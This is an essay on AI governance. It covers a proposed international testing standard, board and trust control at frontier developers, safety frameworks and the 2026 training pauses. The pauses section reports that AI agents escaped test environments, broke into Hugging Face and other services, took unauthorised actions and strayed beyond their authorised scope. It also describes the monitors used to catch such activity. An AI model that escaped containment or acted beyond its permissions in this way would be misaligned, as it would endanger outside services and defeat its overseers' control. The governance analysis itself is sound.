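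Under an approach like Basel's, governments would agree on a minimum test, and each would use national law to require developers to pass it. The national regulator would examine the model itself. A model might fail if it gave a beginner substantial help with making a pathogen, or if the developer refused to let the regulator test it. This is close to what Hassabis and Amodei propose, except that several governments would apply the same test.

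*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) develops the version that evaluates states, called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would certify states whose oversight of civilian AI met agreed minimum standards. Certified states would ban imports of goods that contain or depend on AI from uncertified states, and would restrict exports of chips and other inputs to those states. A developer in an uncertified state would lose foreign customers and suppliers, which would give it a reason to ask its own government for regulation. Each state would inspect its own companies, so the international organisation would not have to.

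Both versions need something to withhold from those who fail. The table shows how well four possibilities would work.

| What governments could withhold | Who controls it | Against an American developer | Against a Chinese developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market access | Each government, or the EU, in its own territory | Possible without American consent | Possible for paid services, but hard for models people can download |
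| Chips | Mainly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Unrealistic without American consent | Already in use through export controls |
| Cloud computing | Mostly American companies | Unrealistic without American consent | Weak, since developers can use data centres in China |
| Public contracts | Each government | Possible, though the government also loses the product | Weak where governments buy little Chinese AI |

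The other G7 members could therefore pressure OpenAI or Google mainly by closing their markets, and the threat would be strongest if several of them required the same test. Each government would still need its own law and would have to be ready to lose a popular product for a while.

Australia, which is not a G7 member, may provide an early example. On 10 November its government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these requirements, backed by "significant penalties". The law firm Piper Alderman's analysis, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), notes that the government has yet to specify a start date or which companies the rules will cover. Canada or Japan could write a compatible law without waiting for a G7 summit.

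The FATF's fifth step is the hardest to copy. Banks avoid listed states because they fear their own regulators, but cloud companies and corporate customers do not yet have a similar reason to avoid untested models. Governments could give them one by making companies liable for harm from models that had not passed the test. A hospital group or an insurer would then have reason to ask for the test result before signing a contract.

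### American consent

The G7 cannot adopt a standard in its own name without the United States, which refused in October to join even a high-level group. Trump prefers what he calls "tremendous self-policing". In September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories have since agreed to put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, as The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported.

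Supporters of a common standard can reply that it would benefit American companies. Macron argued that nobody would pay for American models if they feared losing access at any moment, according to The Indian Express. Developers also dislike conflicting rules. These interests could persuade the United States to accept common tests, but they are much less likely to persuade it to let foreign governments decide whether an American model has passed. The June export order shows that the United States could respond to a ban by withholding models its allies want.

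### China and open-weight models

A standard that covered only American and allied developers would leave out their strongest competitors. Hassabis would apply his test to any frontier model in the American market, including a Chinese one. But ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* finds no reason in his plan, other than access to that market, for foreign companies to submit to American approval. A developer with most of its customers in China could stay out of the American market. China has called for a global organisation open to every country instead of one led by the United States. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and her co-writers also want an international agency, because they don't think a few companies or powerful states should decide AI's future.

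The FATF offers some encouragement, because it began as a club of mostly rich Western countries and China joined in 2007. Amodei hopes for a coalition that similarly becomes so attractive that other countries accept its standards. But China could join the FATF without giving up its ambitions in banking, while a coalition that starts by denying China advanced chips is openly trying to keep it behind. Chinese leaders might respond by building their own supply chain faster.

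The United States and China can also talk without a common standard. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced that the two countries would have a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. An early warning about an agent that had escaped its developer's control could be very useful. But the channel would not let either government inspect the other country's developers, and the rest of the G7 has no part in it.

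Open-weight models are a further difficulty because anyone with suitable computers can run a copy of the published weights, and no regulator can recall the copies. Hassabis warned in Axios' *AI+* (2026) that within 18 months open models could have today's cyber capabilities and pose graver biological and nuclear threats. Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months suggests that he could be right, at least on cyberattacks, since several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. If so, people might be able to download a dangerous ability elsewhere less than a year after a G7 test kept it out of American products.

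Even a delay of months has some value. Software companies could use a tested model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable, which was the purpose of giving Mythos to defenders first. The benefit is smaller for biological weapons, because producing a vaccine takes much longer than patching a program. Regulators could also stop cloud companies from hosting an untested open model, though criminals with their own hardware could still run it.

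The industry is divided over how far to restrict open models. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open models, arguing that they give defenders more tools. Three days later Anthropic's Amodei called for tighter controls on chips and distillation, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Nvidia benefits commercially when many developers need its chips, and Anthropic when rivals cannot copy its closed models. Requiring developers to test open models before publication would be compatible with Huang's argument. Testing would matter more for open models than for closed ones, because developers cannot withdraw an open model once it is published.

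### Speed and capture

The FATF published its first blacklist in 2000, eleven years after its founding. Hassabis wanted his proposed standards body to be working within months, ideally by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If a G7 standard took even three years, developers would release several generations of models before it was in place.

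Governments could save time by separating the law from the tests. A legislature would require developers to pass the tests and establish the power to block a release, and a technical body would revise the tests, perhaps every quarter, as Hassabis suggests. Governments could also start with existing regulators. The European Commission can already order a model off the EU market, so it could begin using a common test while other governments draft their laws.

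But fast-changing tests give more influence to the people who write them, and most of the relevant experts currently work for the developers. This creates a serious risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Mensch gave a similar warning at Evian, and Axios adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors.

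Hassabis has partial answers to this. His plan exempts models below the frontier, puts independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and eventually switches from tests the developers helped write to tests they have never seen. The exemption would help a university or a small start-up, but a company like Mistral would face the full cost just as it caught up with the leaders. Most of the money would also come from the industry, and a body that depends on voluntary contributions from three companies will hesitate to fail their models.

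A compulsory levy would remove that threat, because a developer could not stop paying after a bad result. Governments would also have to approve the pass mark themselves, after hearing from the companies and their critics. Otherwise the developers could agree on a test that all their current models pass, and a G7 government that enforced it would only give legal force to what they already do.

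## Who can overrule the management of a frontier developer

Until governments adopt a binding standard, the company that builds a dangerous model will usually decide whether to hold it back. Whether anyone at the company can overrule the chief executive depends on who chooses the directors, what their duties are, and whether staff and investors will accept the decision. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, staff and investors objected, and he returned as chief executive within days.

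### What a public benefit corporation changes

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. They can spend money on safety if they believe it will help the business in the long run, and courts rarely question such judgments. A decision to give up billions purely to protect the public would be harder to defend in court.

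The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, the company's board must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

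Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A board that discussed a model's risks would probably satisfy this test whether it then released the model or held it back. The form therefore does little to make directors cautious, though it protects cautious directors from their shareholders.

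Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough. At OpenAI, which is still private, 2% was worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*. Users and bystanders whom the model might harm cannot sue to enforce the company's purpose, and the directors owe them no duty under the statute.

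A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI registered as one in Nevada in 2023 and had given up that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported more than a year later.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and later added a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 it planned to end that control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised version, a recapitalisation that turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The foundation would own about a quarter of it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and Microsoft received 27%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

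OpenAI's foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, regardless of the size of its stake. OpenAI set out the terms in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though the memorandum does not describe that power as exclusive. The company needs the foundation's approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue most kinds of shares that vote on directors. The foundation's directors choose their own successors.

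The boards of OpenAI's foundation and company can overlap heavily. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, did not also sit on the company's board, but the other foundation directors may serve on both. Those who do are supervising themselves when the foundation oversees the company.

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore stockholders' financial interests, which they would usually have to balance against other interests. If directors believed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, they could not use the expected revenue to justify releasing the model. But they could sincerely argue that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to fulfil its mission, and this argument would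 often lead to the same decision as the profit motive.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information its directors get, including anything on safety. No other frontier developer has given a body outside its management as clear a power to stop a model. The committee still relies on the company's staff to tell it what the model can do.

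The attorneys general also kept some influence. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. Members of a foundation committee meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff meet it quarterly. These terms give the office time to go to court but not a veto. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

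Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, welcomed two parts of it, the mission-only duty and the committee's power to halt a model. Both can be right, because Hedley was describing formal powers and Weissman was describing how the nonprofit had used its control. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman. A judge dismissed his case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether the conversion was proper.

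The foundation also has a financial interest. Its quarter stake in OpenAI was worth more than $200 billion at the March 2026 valuation, and its charitable work depends on that money. Halting a profitable model would reduce what the foundation can give away.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The main check on management at Anthropic is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs (CNA's *Anthropic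 adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

In practice, the trust's appointees have not always held a majority of the board. loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who held the seats in early October. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, and apparently Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat had been empty since a resignation in May. That left three directors on each side, and because the chief executive could break a tie, Dario Amodei could have won a vote that split along these lines during those months.

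Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it would have to do so through the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* makes the same point about dismissing Amodei. Trustees who wanted to block a release would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them, and the board would then order management to stop. This could take days or weeks, which may be too slow if a release is imminent. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell.

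The trust advises management on major decisions about AI risks. The company must also notify it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Neither arrangement guarantees that the trustees see safety test results or could interpret them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees named above made their careers outside AI safety.

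Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the other special share, Class F. It carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders hold it through Founder LLC, in which each has one vote, so Dario Amodei cannot use it alone. If they do not reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the public shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Google and Amazon hold shares that normally carry no votes.

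Stockholders may be able to get around the trust, but the exact route is hard to establish. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by people who helped design the trust and published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that a supermajority of stockholders would act as a check on the trustees, with the required supermajority growing over time. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, from AI Lab Watch, quotes an older charter with thresholds of 75% and 85% for different groups of shares. But loops found that under the charter in force before the listing, nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Any route around the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October.

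After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters and almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If thezvi is right, the trust is well protected against an outside investor but not against the people it will most likely have to restrain. Anthropic's staff might side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, since many joined because of its mission, though OpenAI's staff did not side with their board in 2023.

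### Companies under a parent or a founder

Google DeepMind has no independent owner or board that could overrule Google. It is a subsidiary of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of the votes through shares with ten votes each. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported. Google's management can therefore release a model over the objection of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, or block one he wants to release.

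At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls roughly 60% of the shareholder votes through a much smaller share of the stock. The directors can legally dismiss him, but he can then vote to replace them. The White House accord that Meta signed in September calls for a board committee, whose members would also owe their seats to his votes. As an example of what such control can lead to, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised child safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

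At SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, the stock-market listing concentrated power in Musk, whereas Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves.

| Developer | Who chooses most of the board | Who could stop a release against management's wishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The foundation's directors, who choose their own successors | The foundation's safety committee or the company's board |
| Anthropic | The trust, whose trustees choose their own successors | The board, whose majority the trust can replace |
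| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through their votes in Alphabet | Google's management or Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace |
| SpaceXAI | Musk, in practice | SpaceX's board, under Musk's control |

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the board's six members made the decision. The other two were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the chair. Nobody seriously disputed that the four had the legal power to dismiss him. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

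Investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

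OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company running without its staff. A frontier developer's value lies largely in what its researchers know and the computing power they use. Microsoft supplied the computing power and was willing to hire the researchers, so the directors risked being left in charge of an organisation that could no longer develop frontier models.

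A board may still be able to stop a model. Delaying a release by two months is a much smaller step than removing a popular chief executive, and most employees would probably not resign over it. The directors also never told the staff of a specific danger, so employees did not have to choose between their shares and public safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion and that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. A board that published test results showing a serious biological risk might have received far more support.

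Anthropic's suppliers could put similar pressure on its board. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google and Amazon also own most of the chips that Anthropic uses. They could make a long pause expensive for Anthropic even without voting shares.

### Whether anyone has overruled management since

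Neither OpenAI's foundation or safety committee nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have overruled management since November 2023. Developers have paused training and withheld models, but that does not count as overruling management if managers chose to do so. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence about whether these bodies can overrule management, because a committee may settle its objections in private and managers who expect a refusal may never ask for approval.

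Management's clearest defeat came from two elected attorneys general, who got OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control of the business when the company had wanted to end that control. They succeeded because OpenAI's charitable status gave them a legal right to intervene and because OpenAI needed their agreement to proceed. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that critics thought the deal had many gaps. Still, the deal changed a decision about who controls the company, which no internal body has visibly done since Altman's return. Anthropic has no charity as its parent, so an attorney general would have less power over it.

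### What a stock-market listing changes

SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June 2026. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for an IPO in June but had not settled on a date, and said some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

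A company that lists its shares must disclose more about who controls it. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a prospectus is better evidence than a blog post. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Investors who have read this warning will find it harder to complain when the company gives up revenue for safety.

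The listing strengthened Anthropic's founders more than its trust. Preferred shareholders used to elect one director. Now the founders, with their 50.1%, decide all three seats that the trust does not control. The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

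If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the founders' special share without paying for it. The trust would keep its right to elect directors, and public shareholders would fill the other seats. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so outsiders could not replace every director at once.

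Financial pressure could weaken this structure without any change to the votes. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, so a model that earned nothing for six months would leave a large gap. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the listing, together enough to cover the next year's commitments three times over. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and Anthropic can afford to keep that promise for at least the next year or two.

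Employees' incentives are harder to predict. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most existing holders must wait for up to 180 days. Selling makes it easier to resign on principle, but employees still waiting to sell will lose money if a safety scare or a delayed model lowers the share price.

### Whether such structures can withstand profit pressure

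In 2020, well before these listings, the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued that corporate leaders have strong incentives to serve shareholders and few to protect anyone else, so giving them discretion to consider other interests changes little. Their argument applies directly to the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, because directors with those same incentives decide how much weight to give profit.

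The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called a related problem amoral drift. Suppose a buyer offers a high price for a responsible company in order to run it less responsibly. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sell anyway, reasoning that a single refusal will not stop it. The company then changes hands although most of its owners would have preferred otherwise. Anthropic's special shares largely prevent this, because a buyer could own every public share and still be unable to elect a majority of the board. The shares do less to keep employees from leaving if the company's caution is costing them money, since each can reason that one person's staying will not change the outcome.

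Supporters of special shares reply that freedom from quarterly pressure lets founders plan for the long term, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains. But it also lets founders pursue whatever else they want, including growth. The case for the Anthropic trust is stronger because its members do not gain from growth. Its designers call it a "modest experiment", which is fair because it has not yet shown publicly that it can win a dispute.

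Older companies offer some evidence that such arrangements can last. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares Anthropic with The New York Times, where a family trust controls the shares that elect about 70% of the directors. In Denmark, charitable foundations control several large listed companies, and research by Steen Thomsen and others has found that such companies tend to survive longer than comparable ones. In October 2025 the foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk fell out with the company's board. The chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation installed its own chair as head of the board, prevailing where OpenAI's nonprofit had failed in 2023.

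However, the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted faster commercial change, so its staff and investors had no obvious reason to revolt. A foundation that demanded a costly delay would be more likely to face a revolt. Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann also found that foundation-owned companies performed better financially when the foundation's board kept its distance from the company's managers. They did not measure safety, but a board will find it easier to refuse a release if its members did not help plan it. OpenAI has guaranteed that distance for only two of its foundation's directors.

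## How developers decide to pause or withhold a model

Managers, rather than boards or trusts, usually make the everyday decisions about a model. At OpenAI and Anthropic, they work from a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities require safeguards and which require a halt. Both companies paused training and held back models in 2026, so their actions can now be compared with their promises.

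### From a threshold to a decision

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no new version seems to have appeared by the end of November. The framework is easiest to follow through the case of the model OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra.

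1. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
2. OpenAI tests the model. On 7 August it had early evidence that Astra might be Critical, and after more tests it confirmed the rating on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. No earlier OpenAI model had received it.
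3. The rating determines when safeguards must be in place: before deployment for a High model, and already during development for a Critical one. From 7 August OpenAI therefore monitored every use of Astra with tools, and it paused Astra work that did not yet meet its strictest security rules.
4. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, but management makes the final decision, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. The foundation's safety committee oversees the process.
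5. OpenAI can relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival, the exception missing from its G7 report. It has promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

"Sufficient" is the hardest word to define, because OpenAI decides when safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique by one researcher, approved of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also called the Critical threshold for cyberattacks extremely high, and Astra reached that threshold less than a year and a half later.

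A Critical rating governs who gets a model and under what controls, but it does not keep the model off the market. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after confirming the rating. On 5 November the company gave GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical model built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, and it planned to extend access to all approved customers of that programme within weeks (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). There is a good argument for releasing such a model, because OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla could then start to repair.

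### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy defined capability levels and the protections each level required. Anthropic had promised to pause if a model reached a level before the required protections were ready.

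Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its safety goals and Risk Reports, which outside experts sometimes review. It has moved much of what it thinks developers should do into recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic has thus made the position of rivals part of its main rule, while OpenAI treats a careless rival as grounds for an exception.

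Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that in the policy Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding.

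Some readers of Karnofsky's post were not satisfied. One recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Karnofsky is right about the text, but the old promise would have mattered most when competitors were racing ahead, and Anthropic withdrew it in that situation.

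The new policy did strengthen the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The trustees are therefore more likely to hear about a danger.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means that much of the shortfall came from companies not doing things that at least one competitor already did.

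Nearly all the companies failed to specify a capability at which they would pause development or to quantify the risk they would tolerate. These grades measure the companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, and they predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent but grades companies on much more than their frameworks.

### The pauses of 2026

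| What the developer stopped | Trigger | Length | How the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned training run | The July attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's announcement of 18 August |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October | An OpenAI report in late September |
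| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Not released by 18 November | A press report of 28 September |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and riskier training environments | Three incidents of unauthorised actions by its agents | Several weeks for the training environments | A company blog post around 1 September |
| Anthropic: the start of training for its next frontier model | No specific incident | At least six weeks, from November to January | Amodei's essay of 30 November |

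Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the first pause followed an attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then cleared the work to resume piece by piece. It first disclosed this publicly a month later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

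OpenAI had not given a Critical rating to the model that attacked Hugging Face, so its Preparedness Framework had not required Critical-level safeguards for it. The incident itself caused the stop. The framework did affect Astra, however. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier developer holding up a model specifically over cyber concerns.

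OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping work at short notice. An automated system monitors models during training and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the staff on duty to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored, which is a large expense for a company of OpenAI's size.

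Even so, on 20 September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which does not fit an 11-day pause and is probably a mistake. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access.

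GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case in the table that reached the public through the press. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests and that OpenAI had shelved an October release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company was holding the model back to meet its safety standards. It also describes a new procedure that requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before it goes to customers.

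Anthropic's incidents also happened during testing. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. When it disclosed this, it had resumed most reinforcement learning, but not in all of the high-risk environments.

The delay announced on 30 November is different because nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model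 to help build its successors, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

The published accounts attribute these decisions to the companies and give no sign that a board or trust forced any of them on management. Almost all of these accounts come from the developers. If OpenAI had decided in September to keep training, outsiders would probably not have known there was a decision to make.

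### Why a developer might release anyway

Suppose two developers have each built a model that needs better safeguards. Each can release it now or wait. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for that developer.

| | B waits | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| A releases | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B waits, A gets 8 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 4 by releasing and 2 by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 4 each, although each would have got 6 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table includes only the companies' gains and leaves out any harm to the public.

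Suppose a government imposes a penalty worth 3 on any developer that releases early. If B waits, A now gets 5 by releasing early and 6 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 1 by releasing early and 2 by waiting. Waiting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both wait and get 6. Any penalty above 2 would have this effect. Both companies do better than they would without the penalty, and neither has to pay it.

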